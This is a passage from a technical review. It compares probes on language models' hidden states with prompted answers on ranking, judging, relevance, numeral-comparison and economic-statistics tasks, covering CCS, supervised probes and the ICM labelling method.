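| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | Better at all sizes |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | Better except in one case, at 0.5 |
| Mistral | 12, 22, 123 | Better at all sizes |

In 2023 the probe's lead over prompting was largest in the small models and narrow at 7 billion parameters. Here the lead persisted in models up to 17 times that size, even though instruction tuning should have improved their prompted answers.

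Within a family, probing a small model also almost always beat prompting a much larger one. This implies a large gap between probing and prompting in the small model. Suppose prompting scores 0.60 in a small model and 0.70 in a large one, and a probe on the small model scores 0.74. The small model's gap is then 0.14, more than the 0.10 that prompting gains from the increase in size. The large model's gap also depends on how much the probe improves with size, so this result alone doesn't establish that gaps shrink in larger models. Maiya and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as newer models get better at following instructions, but they did not measure this.

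Supervised probes did even better at every size, and labels helped most on the text-quality datasets. Maiya and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the subjectivity of those tasks, where the probe learns the preferences of a particular group of raters from the labels. Some of the gain may therefore reflect information about the raters rather than knowledge that the unsupervised probe missed.

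On MT-Bench, supervised probes improved smoothly from layer to layer and levelled off 40% to 50% of the way through the model. Unsupervised probes stayed at an F1 of roughly 0.5, then jumped to about 0.8 at some layer in the first half of the model. The jump came earlier in larger models of the same family. Maiya and colleagues describe the score before the jump as moderately better than random, although random guessing would score about the same.

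### One direction for several criteria

To test whether the probes generalised, Maiya and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.1 70B with each of the six datasets and tested it on the other five. Each row below summarises the F1 scores on one dataset of the five probes trained on the others.

| Test dataset | Unsupervised, range | Supervised, range | Supervised, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | 0.77 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.70 |
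| SummEval | 0.76 | 0.58–0.77 | 0.68 |
| HANNA | 0.70–0.71 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.66 |
| ROCStories | 0.98–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.83 |
| MCTACO | 0.95 | 0.67–0.96 | 0.77 |
| CaTeRS | 0.78 | 0.62–0.77 | 0.71 |

The unsupervised scores hardly depend on the training data. A probe trained on news summaries picks the right ending to a story as reliably as one trained on common-sense questions. Most pairs of unsupervised directions also had a cosine similarity above 0.7, ignoring sign, whereas the similarities between supervised directions clustered around zero.

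Training on labels can give a probe a direction that generalizes poorly, because many directions fit 5,000 examples when the hidden states have 8,192 coordinates. Yet supervised probes trained on ROCStories or MCTACO scored within 0.02 of the unsupervised probes on every other dataset. In both tasks the correct answer is the more sensible one, which may be close to what the unsupervised probe finds without labels.

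The shared direction may represent whether the choice just named fits the question, whatever the question is, and probably has little to do with coherence or time specifically. One probe would then be able to rank texts by any criterion in the prompt, without having to find a separate direction for area, depth or date. The models may not use this direction, since removing it hardly changed their prompted judgements.

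Misleading examples lowered the scores of both methods. LLMBar pairs two replies to each instruction, only one of which follows it properly. In its adversarial subsets, the wrong reply looks better on the surface. Maiya and colleagues trained probes on the ordinary subsets and tested them on the adversarial ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probes lost less accuracy than prompting on all but one subset. Results for four smaller models were similar, and the probes' advantage in robustness again looked largest in a small model, Gemma 2 2B, the smallest tested.

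### Three things that can change with size

Larger models could differ from smaller ones in what information they encode, how salient it is, and how well their output expresses it. Each method depends on a different combination of these. A supervised probe works only if the information is encoded in a form it can read. An unsupervised probe has no labels, so the information must also be salient. Prompting doesn't require salience in this sense, but the model has to turn the information into the right answer.

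This distinction is an interpretation of the results, not something that Maiya and colleagues set out to measure. It can be put in numbers by using the supervised probe as a reference:

salience loss = supervised accuracy − unsupervised accuracy

expression loss = supervised accuracy − prompted accuracy

unsupervised probe's lead over prompting = expression loss − salience loss

In the 2022 CCS experiments, the expression loss averaged 16.5 points and the salience loss 12.5, so CCS led by 4 points. This lead is the difference between two larger losses, so a change in either can alter it.

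| What improves with size | Supervised probe | Unsupervised probe | Prompting | Lead of the unsupervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More is encoded | Rises | Rises | Rises | Little change if all rise equally |
| It becomes more salient | Same | Rises | Same | Grows |
| The output expresses it better | Same | Same | Rises | Shrinks |

The results by layer are the best evidence that salience changes. In the early layers, supervised probes found useful information while unsupervised probes were still near chance. The jump in unsupervised probes' performance came earlier in larger models, so salience seems to develop sooner in those models. Low salience might also explain the exception at 0.5 billion parameters, where an unsupervised probe may have found some other feature.

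Low salience may also have contributed to the narrow gap in MPT-7B. Stoehr and colleagues used single-item prompts, which lacked the contrast pairs that help make a judgement salient, so a CCR probe could do worse than prompting in a large model where the probes of Maiya and colleagues would not.

The supervised probe is only a rough reference. If prompting beats it, the expression loss becomes negative.

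*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found that in pairwise comparisons, the larger model of a family usually agreed more with human judgements than the smaller one. Mistral and Command R were exceptions when the two replies answered the same hateful post. Better encoding and better expression would both produce the general trend, and prompting without probes can't distinguish them.

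### Stronger judges and misleading surface features

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) examined a wider range of sizes, with 64 open models from 0.36 to 405 billion parameters. Their main comparison tested 50 judges on eight sets of paired answers and compared their verdicts with supervised probes on the same models. The probes did better on average in all 21 model families.

The results are grouped by the judges' accuracy rather than by model size. The weakest quarter of judges had an average accuracy of 0.50, and probing raised it to 0.65. The strongest quarter improved from about 0.67 to 0.73, less than half as much. If larger models tend to be better judges, probing should tend to help them less. But model families differ in more than size, and a judge near chance has the most room to improve.

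The type of comparison mattered more than the quality of the judge. The table shows four of the eight benchmarks, with verdicts averaged over both orders. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier given only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Verdict | Supervised probe | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.456 | 0.846 | 0.80 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.684 | 0.907 | 0.96 |
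| JudgeBench | 0.545 | 0.548 | 0.52 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.582 | 0.555 | 0.49 |

On LLMBar the verdicts were worse than guessing because the judges chose the more impressive reply over the better one. A probe trained with labels could have just learned to choose the shorter reply. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still scored 0.686, compared with 0.507 for a probe trained on shuffled labels. So the hidden states contained more information than the verdicts expressed, though much less than the first figure suggests. Where length did not help predict the answer, the probe did no better than a verdict averaged over two orders.

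They also found that probes had no advantage on two tasks where a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric. Others have found that probes do help with pointwise scoring when the model's output is badly calibrated. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that probes recovered useful information from Qwen3 14B and from Prometheus, a model built for judging, where the output probabilities were unreliable.

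### Relevance judgements and skewed scales

Search engines rank documents by relevance, and their developers increasingly use language models to label relevance. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (Bernardelle, Mohtadi et al., 2026) compared such labels with supervised probes in six instruction-tuned models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. People had rated 11,386 passages from 0 to 3 for how well they answered one of 54 search queries. The researchers put all passages for a query in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe couldn't benefit from having seen the query in training.

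The table compares how well each method identified passages that people rated 2 or 3. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with people and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column shows how often the model gave a 2 or 3. People did so for 14.7% of passages.

| Model | Probe | Generated label | Labels of 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.272 | 0.333 | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.298 | 0.353 | 30.7% |
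| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.324 | 0.375 | 26.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.248 | 0.168 | 52.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.237 | 0.182 | 53.3% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.237 | 0.165 | 58.2% |

The probe outperforms prompting only in the three models that gave high ratings to more than half of the passages. These models may have distinguished better passages from worse ones but rated too generously. A probe trained on human labels learns how common high ratings are, an advantage that a stricter cutoff for the model's own ratings might partly remove. If a rating of 1 also counts as relevant, the probe outperforms prompting in every model except Qwen2.5-7B.

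Bernardelle and colleagues also used both sets of labels to rank competing search systems. The probe's labels often gave a ranking closer to the official one, most clearly for Llama, Gemma and Aya. A skewed scale can therefore distort the ranking of systems as well as individual labels.

The range of model sizes is too narrow to test the effect of size, but the three Qwen models are successive generations. On the full 0-to-3 relevance scale, using a version of kappa that penalises large errors more, their probes scored 0.395, 0.427 and 0.443, and their generated labels scored 0.430, 0.439 and 0.419. This would be consistent with later models encoding relevance better without expressing it better. But the differences are about as small as the variation between test splits, so the trend may not be real.

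### Analogies, and closed models that match a probe

Prompting a much stronger model can close even a very large gap between probing and prompting in a small model. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested this with two ranking tasks in *When Models Know More Than They Say*. In the first, a model received a phrase from a Latin sermon by Augustine and ranked other phrases from the sermon by how closely they paralleled it in style and structure. In the second, it ranked short stories by how well they matched the underlying message of a given story. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 if every true match ranks above every false one.

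| Task | Probe on Llama | Prompted Llama, 1B | Prompted Llama, 8B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical parallels | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Story analogies | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

On the sermons, a small supervised neural network trained on the hidden states of a 1-billion-parameter model did as well as prompting the two closed models. Prompting the 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked no better than prompting the 1-billion-parameter one. Taken at face value, these results mean that the small model encodes the parallels but can't produce them in its answers, and that something in the closed models' size or training lets them do so.

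But a rule based only on the distance between phrases scored 0.98, because Augustine usually placed parallel phrases close together. The probe used hidden states computed from the whole sermon, which can carry information about position. The prompted models received the candidates in random order with 50 tokens of context. The probe may therefore have succeeded by using the phrases' positions, which were deliberately left out of the prompts, so the jump from 0.18 to 0.93 is weak evidence that the small model represented the answers internally but failed to output them.

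The probe loses its lead on the story task, which has no such shortcut. The prompted Llama models ordered 45% to 49% of pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing. If the probe's candidate lists had a similar mix of matches and non-matches, its score of 0.35, equal to that of prompting, suggests that it also detected little. The closed models must encode something about these analogies that neither method extracted from the small ones. On this task, a stronger model seems to help mainly because of what it encodes, although nobody outside the companies can check this by probing GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

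### Judges that reason before answering

Many current judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which changes what a comparison between probing and prompting measures. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that had to fill in a reasoning field before the verdict field. The written reasoning had already settled the verdict, so the probabilities of the verdict words were a poor measure of how close the decision had been. Averaging those probabilities over both presentation orders still corrects for some position bias, but it no longer helps much in identifying near-ties.

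*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper, cites findings that the hidden states of reasoning models contain information about whether an answer will be correct before the text has fully stated the reasoning. A probe could therefore predict a verdict before the model generates the rest of the text. This would save time, but it would not mean that the probe had more information than the finished answer contains.

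The larger comparisons leave this mostly untested. Mukherjee and Sitaram included reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, but took each verdict from the output scores at a single position. Bernardelle and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. A fair test would compare a probe before the reasoning, a probe after it, and the final verdict, at several sizes of the same model.

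### Consistency between labels instead of hidden states

A probe is not the only way to exploit consistency without correct answers. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method that Wen and colleagues introduced for labelling comparisons, applies the idea to the labels a model gives and never looks at its hidden states. It searches for a set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

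The first part measures mutual predictability, the probability the model assigns to a label given the other labeled examples. The constant α, initially 50, sets the weight of this part relative to contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as "True".

There are 16 ways to label these four claims true or false: Russia is larger than Canada, Canada is larger than Russia, China is larger than Fiji, and Fiji is larger than China. If exactly one claim in each pair must be true, four labelings remain: one entirely right, one entirely wrong and two half right. Mutual predictability should count against the half-right labelings, because no single idea of size explains both answers. It should also count against the entirely wrong labeling, because the model has learned how "True" is used in ordinary text. ICM can therefore often determine the direction, which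 CCS and CCR leave open, but it doesn't check for cycles among three items.

Trying every combination of labels is impossible for thousands of examples, so ICM builds the set step by step. It starts with about eight random labels, then picks another example and gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels. If this creates a contradiction, the method tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best. It accepts a change that raises the total score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, though less often as the search continues. This lets it correct early mistakes. The finished labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as training data for the model.

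Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3 base models, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the other two tasks below. The comparison data from Alpaca contain two chatbot replies to each request, and the model has to pick the more helpful and harmless one. The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two directions.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain prompting, approximate | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
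|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false answers (TruthfulQA) | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Pairs of chatbot replies (Alpaca) | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

For the chatbot replies, each supplied training label came from one person, while the test used the majority vote of four. ICM's labels apparently predicted the majority vote better than one person's did. In a second comparison task, the model had to pick which of two blog posts was more likely to have a male author. ICM scored 79.7%, close to the 80.5% achieved with correct labels and far above the human annotators' 60%.

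Plain prompting of the base model was close to guessing on Alpaca, so the model seemed to contain much information that its answers didn't reflect. CCS recovered almost none of this information, while a method that uses only the model's output recovered much more. This complicates the case for probing, because poor results from one prompt don't prove that the information can be reached only through hidden states.

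The poor result for CCS also contrasts with the F1 of about 0.8 that Maiya and colleagues obtained on chatbot replies. The two studies used different probes, datasets and measures, but Maiya and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models, while Wen and colleagues used base models. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found CCS unreliable on base models. Instruction tuning may make a judgement of quality more salient as well as easier to express, which would help both unsupervised probes and prompts. Testing the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model with the same probe would settle this.

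ICM worked better with more capable models. On TruthfulQA, it did somewhat worse than training on correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter model but matched it with a 70-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train reward models, which score chatbot replies. With 5,000 comparisons, average accuracy rose from 0.69 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.79 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Compared with 5,000 human labels, however, ICM was slightly better for Haiku but worse for Sonnet. The stronger model evidently gained more from good labels, particularly on two difficult test sets where the other reward models were mostly near chance.

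ICM fails when the intended criterion isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge quality, and ICM did no better than guessing. Without its rule against contradictions, ICM also almost always gave every Alpaca comparison the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

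In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both the successes and the failure on poems. They show that ICM is closely related to a search for the set of answers that the pretrained model can describe most compactly, so its guidance comes from what the model learned from its training text. According to their theory, ICM should succeed when the model's predictions are close to the process that produced the correct answers. That holds for widely shared ideas of truth or helpfulness, but not for one person's fondness for poems about the sun.

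Methods that rely on a shared idea can pick the wrong one for the task. Canavan and colleagues tested a method related to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. When statements differed in both truth and political leaning, most of the methods they tested tended to sort them by politics, even when the prompt asked about truth.

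## Probes trained with labels, and how large the gap really is

A method without labels can sort statements by their politics instead of their truth, and nothing in its training will correct the mistake. Labels prevent this, because a direction that tracks politics gets many of the training examples wrong. If a supervised probe does well on new items, the hidden states must contain information that a linear function can use to predict the right answer.

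A probe trained with labels is harder to compare with a prompt, because the labels also teach it what the researchers meant by the question, how common each answer is, and which other features of an item tend to go with the right answer. For example, the probe might combine what the model encodes about incomes and house prices to rank counties by mortgage arrears, even if the model never stored any arrears rates. The prompted model doesn't get this information. Some of the gap between the probe and the prompt therefore comes from the labels, and some may come from a poor prompt.

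### Comparing numbers in different notations

Yuchi and colleagues found one of the largest recorded gaps between probes and prompting, using questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They generated 11,200 questions with numbers of two to nine digits, then trained probes on 8,000, used 1,600 to choose settings and kept 1,600 for the test. The prompts included one solved example.

| Accuracy (%) | Prompted | Supervised probe | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with probe loss |
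|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Mean | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

With prompting alone, GPT-4.1 scored 94.2% and GPT-4.1-mini scored 92.1%, so probes on the small models did about as well as these closed models.

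Some of the small models' errors depended more on the solved example than on the numbers. Two models, Llama-2 and Mistral, almost always named the second number. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2 switched too, always choosing the position that held the correct answer in the example. Mistral did the same to a lesser extent. Every model improved when given up to five examples in which the correct answer alternated between positions. The position bias disappeared in Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2, but not in the DeepSeek model based on Llama.

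Yuchi and colleagues emphasise the results with one example because they think such a basic comparison should need as little help as possible. That is a fair way to test a skill, but a poor way to find the most a model can state, which anyone making a claim about hidden knowledge needs to know.

Extra examples did not help with nearly equal numbers. When two numbers differed by less than about 7%, the small models stayed near chance even with five examples, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75% to 85% right. The question about 5.7 × 10² and 580 belongs to this group, since 580 is less than 2% larger than 570.

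One kind of probe also did poorly on close pairs. Yuchi and colleagues trained a regression probe to predict the size of each number from the hidden state at its last token. On Mistral, its median error was about 2.3%. Comparing two of these predictions to find the larger number was no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. A second kind of probe predicted the larger number directly from the hidden state at the end of the question. It was also less accurate on close pairs, but in four of the seven models it did much better than comparing the two predicted sizes. The researchers infer that these models compare the numbers internally, as well as encoding their sizes.

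CCR's single-item probes resemble the first kind, since they score each item alone and compare the scores afterwards. If the numeral results carry over, such probes will be least accurate on items next to each other in a ranking, like Canada and China. Using hidden states from a pairwise question could help with those pairs.

The size probes also generalized less well than their accuracy suggests. The probe for Mistral explained over 99.8% of the variation in size when trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation. When trained only on ordinary decimals, it explained 56% of the variation among numbers in scientific notation, and the reverse test, training on scientific notation and testing on ordinary decimals, gave 34%. On numbers from real scientific papers, the median error rose to 19%.

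### Giving the output the same labels

The last two columns of the table come from an experiment that makes the comparison fairer. Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models, meaning that they trained them further, on the 8,000 questions that the probes had learned from. The models' answers then averaged 91.6%. This splits the average gap into two parts:

probe − prompted = (probe − fine-tuned) + (fine-tuned − prompted)

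39.1 points = 4.8 points + 34.3 points

Fine-tuning the model on the labels used to train the probe closes nearly seven eighths of the gap. Fine-tuned Llama-3.1 even answered more accurately than its probe.

Fine-tuning changes the models' weights, so it may have taught them to report a comparison they were already making, or to make the comparison better. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which happened, so we can't conclude that seven eighths of the gap was an illusion. The figures do show that a 39-point gap doesn't have to involve anything the models are unable to express in their output.

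The researchers then added the probe's own loss to the training:

total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The second term rewards the model for hidden states that separate the two possible answers, at a layer 90% of the way through the model. Average accuracy rose to 94.8%. Accuracy rose 11 points for the DeepSeek model based on Qwen but fell slightly for Llama-3.1.

Yuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that better internal representations cause better answers. Consistent with this, models whose first three layers supported better probes also tended to answer better, even though the best probes used much later layers. The researchers suspect that the clearest representations arise too late in the computation to help with the answer. But there are only seven models, and the added loss may help simply because it trains the model on the labels a second time. Changing the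 hidden states while a model answers would test the causal claim more directly.

### Economic statistics

Numerals have an exact order that anyone can compute. Economic statistics are closer to the lists of lakes and countries, because the model must have learned something about each item. In the Bank of England working paper *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tested language models on 3,142 US counties, 1,986 listed US firms, and regions of Britain, Germany and the European Union.

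The researchers gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They took one estimate from the model's completion and another from a linear regression on the hidden state at the last token. For the counties, they kept whole states out of the training data, so the regression could not learn from other counties in the same state. They scored both methods by Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the estimates with the true ranks. As with Kendall's tau, 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

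| Statistic | Model's answer | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Rent for two bedrooms, US counties | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Total assets, US firms | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Ratio of costs to revenue, US firms | −0.03 | 0.60 |
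| Ratio of share price to book value, US firms | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Life expectancy, EU regions | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The probe beat the model's answers in most of these comparisons, by the widest margin where the answers were worst. On familiar statistics, the answers were as good as the probe's estimates or better. For example, the model recalled the exact population of many counties, which the probe could not do.

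For less familiar statistics, the model often gave the same few values, and for hospital beds in German districts it gave the same number every time. Such answers leave many items tied, which is a general weakness of pointwise prompting. Buckmann and colleagues compared the probe only with the number the model wrote. Asking pairwise questions, or averaging the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities, might have broken some of the ties.

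A direct question, five solved examples and an instruction to think carefully all did worse on average as prompts than the unfinished sentence. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5 32B, the ordinary model it is based on. The reasoning model did much better on the three county statistics where the ordinary model was weakest, but showed no consistent gain overall. A probe on the ordinary model beat both models' answers on most statistics.

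With only 25 labelled items, the probe still ranked most statistics better than the model's answers did, by 0.05 on average. In a further experiment, the researchers used no true values of the target statistic. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states and the true values of the other statistics in the same dataset, then used it to predict the target statistic. This usually did worse than the model's own answers. When they added those answers to the training data as if they were all correct, the network beat the answers on almost every statistic, by 0.07 on average.

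This is the paper's best evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the answers. However, training on true values of related statistics still gave the network some outside information, since a county's mortgage arrears tend to correlate with its income.

In another test, Buckmann and colleagues replaced the full sentence with only a name and a year, such as "Orange County, California in 2019". For US firms, the probe did equally well on most statistics, although the prompt didn't ask for a debt ratio or a return on assets. The regression probably estimated them from general information about each firm. The researchers accept this, and describe what they extract as generalised knowledge of firms and regions. The phrase "know more than they say" is harder to apply here, because such a probe may produce a good ranking that the model never computes.

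The paper also compares models with 1, 3.8, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probe's rankings improved steadily with size, while the models' answers improved less regularly. The probe's average lead was larger in the two small models, but it was still 0.16 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The figure for the largest model may be too low, because its hidden states came from a heavily compressed copy and its answers from the full version.

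Researchers have also found that probes for attributes a model declines to discuss give scores that correlate with the model's own pairwise rankings.

### Ranking the possible answers to one question

In the economic study, the probe learned from true values of the statistic it had to estimate. Gekhman and colleagues designed their test so that a probe could learn much less about the answers from its labels. Their main measure, K, is the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if this holds for every pair and 0 otherwise. On a question about the Volvo B58 bus, the probe had a K* of 1 and the best prompt had a K* of 0.

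Because both answers in a pair belong to the same question, a probe can't do better by recognising easy questions. That would raise the scores of the correct and incorrect answers by the same amount, so their order would not change.

The roughly 1,700 questions asked for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model mark them. No person, company or work appeared in both the training and test questions, so the probe could not learn the test answers from its labels. The researchers trained the probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, because if a model hasn't learned who wrote a book, the probe can't learn from its hidden states how a right answer differs from a wrong one.

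Gekhman and colleagues define a model as having hidden knowledge if the probe's K is higher than that of every scoring method based on output probabilities. Nobody can try every method, so they tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and the probability of "True" when the model has to judge the answer. The last one was the best in every setting, but unlike the probe, it had no labelled examples to learn from.

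The average gap of 40% is relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, which is 20 percentage points, would count as 40%. The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. Qwen3-32B, which the researchers tested with 200 sampled answers per question, had a gap of 12.5%. The largest model therefore had the smallest gap, but Llama's was only slightly larger with a quarter of the parameters.

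For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This limits the probe's usefulness, because it can't choose an answer that isn't among the samples. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's default answer and 22.3% for choosing by generation probability alone. The probe reached 32.0% when they added the missing correct answers to the candidates, but this requires already knowing those answers.

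A ranking task avoids this difficulty because the items are given and the model only has to order them. Failures to generate an answer are therefore not evidence of a gap between probes and prompting on rankings. The results for "True" are more relevant because the model is also judging candidates it was given.

### How a better prompt can close the gap

A prompt can fail just because of the answer word it asks for. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) asked models to judge answers with the usual words reversed, so that "No", "False" or "0" meant an answer was correct. The scores below are AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

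| Model | "No" means correct | "False" means correct | "0" means correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.479 | 0.469 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.579 | 0.453 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.802 | 0.753 | 0.838 |

If a probe on Llama scored 0.75, it would seem to have uncovered a great deal of hidden knowledge compared with the prompt with "No", but it would have uncovered none compared with the prompt with "0". Few people would use these deliberately awkward prompts as a baseline, but less obvious choices may matter too.

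One of them is how to read a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's output with a very simple probe on such questions. The probe's direction was the average difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect options, taken over fifty questions with known answers. A probe trained by logistic regression on the same fifty questions scored within about two points of it.

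On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 66.5% for Gemma-2-2B and from 35.0% to 44.7% for Llama-3.2-1B. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the gain over the models' output reached 32 points on factual benchmarks and was 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

The paper also shows that accuracy depends heavily on what the labels contrast. When the researchers subtracted the hidden state for the question alone, instead of those for wrong answers, Gemma's accuracy fell to 27.6%, close to guessing among four options. The resulting direction was more consistent across questions than the successful one, but it mostly encoded the presence of an answer.

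In these comparisons, each option's output score was the probability the model assigned to its wording, given only the question. The options never appeared together in the prompt, and a true statement in unusual words could easily score lower than a false one in common words. A prompt that listed the options and asked for a letter would avoid both problems, so part of the gap may come from how the models were prompted.

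The larger gain on TruthfulQA could arise because models repeat popular errors while encoding that they are errors. It could also arise because correct answers in TruthfulQA share features, such as cautious wording, that a probe can learn from fifty examples. In two models, the direction learned from TruthfulQA was nearly at right angles to the one learned from ARC-Challenge, and the ARC direction did not work on TruthfulQA. These results fit two explanations equally well: the models may store two kinds of correctness separately, or one of the probes may have learned a quirk of its dataset.

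### Confidence and easy questions

Even if the comparison uses a strong prompt, a probe that predicts which of a model's answers are right may only be measuring the model's confidence, which the output probabilities already show.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured this overlap. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. In GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the highest output probability and the length of the hidden-state vector, and to 0.211 after a further control for the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. Across 14 models, the first two controls together removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, and between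 44% and 76% in individual models.

Ranking results should not be reduced by these percentages. The loss is computed directly from the output probabilities, so a large overlap with confidence is expected. The method can still be applied to ranking, by taking pairs with equally wide gaps between "Yes" and "No" and checking whether the probe still separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

The signal that remained after the correction did not depend on size in any simple way. It was clear in Llama's 1-billion-parameter model but not in the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models. In Pythia, a family of models trained in the same way at different sizes, the signal nearly vanished in the 410-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter models, which have the same number of layers and attention heads. Six other configurations kept the signal.

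*No Answer Needed* (2025) found another sign of overlap. It trained a direction to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Questions the model answered with "I don't know" lay at the far negative end of this direction, beyond those it got wrong. The paper acknowledges that this could also be called a confidence direction.

A probe may even be detecting something that has little to do with the model it was trained on. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) also predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. They trained one probe on that model's hidden states and others on those of different models. If Qwen's hidden states predict Llama's mistakes as well as Llama's own do, the probe has probably learned which questions are hard.

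On three sets of factual questions, predicting a model's mistakes from its own hidden states instead of the best alternative changed AUROC by between −0.014 and +0.021. Only Gemma's hidden states had a reliable advantage, and they were usually the best at predicting the other models' mistakes too. On mathematics, no model's own hidden states had an advantage.

But models tend to fail on the same questions. Their correctness matched on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so information that predicts one model's success also helps predict another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On the factual ones, the three main models' own hidden states now did better by 0.015 to 0.034. This advantage was absent in early layers and grew with depth, which would fit a model retrieving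 facts that it in particular has stored. There was again no advantage on the mathematical questions. The larger Qwen3-32B followed the same pattern on two of the three factual sets.

Even this small advantage may be overstated. On questions where two models disagree, any sign of the second model's own success in its hidden states points to the wrong answer for the first. Selecting these questions therefore turns a shortcut into a handicap for the probe on the second model, rather than just removing it. The result is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, but how much is uncertain.

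For rankings, the right control depends on the claim. A probe that orders rivers by length should work on any model that has learned the lengths, so success with several models does not count against it. But if a probe predicts which comparisons Llama will get wrong, success with several models is a reason for doubt. The probe may be detecting only that rivers of similar length are harder to compare than rivers of very different length, such as the Danube and the Nile.

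## What the probe has found: competing features and interventions

A probe can find a real feature of the hidden states that is the wrong one, such as how hard two rivers are to compare instead of which one is longer. Labels push a supervised probe towards the right answers, but an unsupervised probe has only its loss to guide it. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* argues that the CCS loss cannot distinguish knowledge from other features, and supports this with two proofs and with experiments that use prompts designed to make probes find the wrong feature.

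### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

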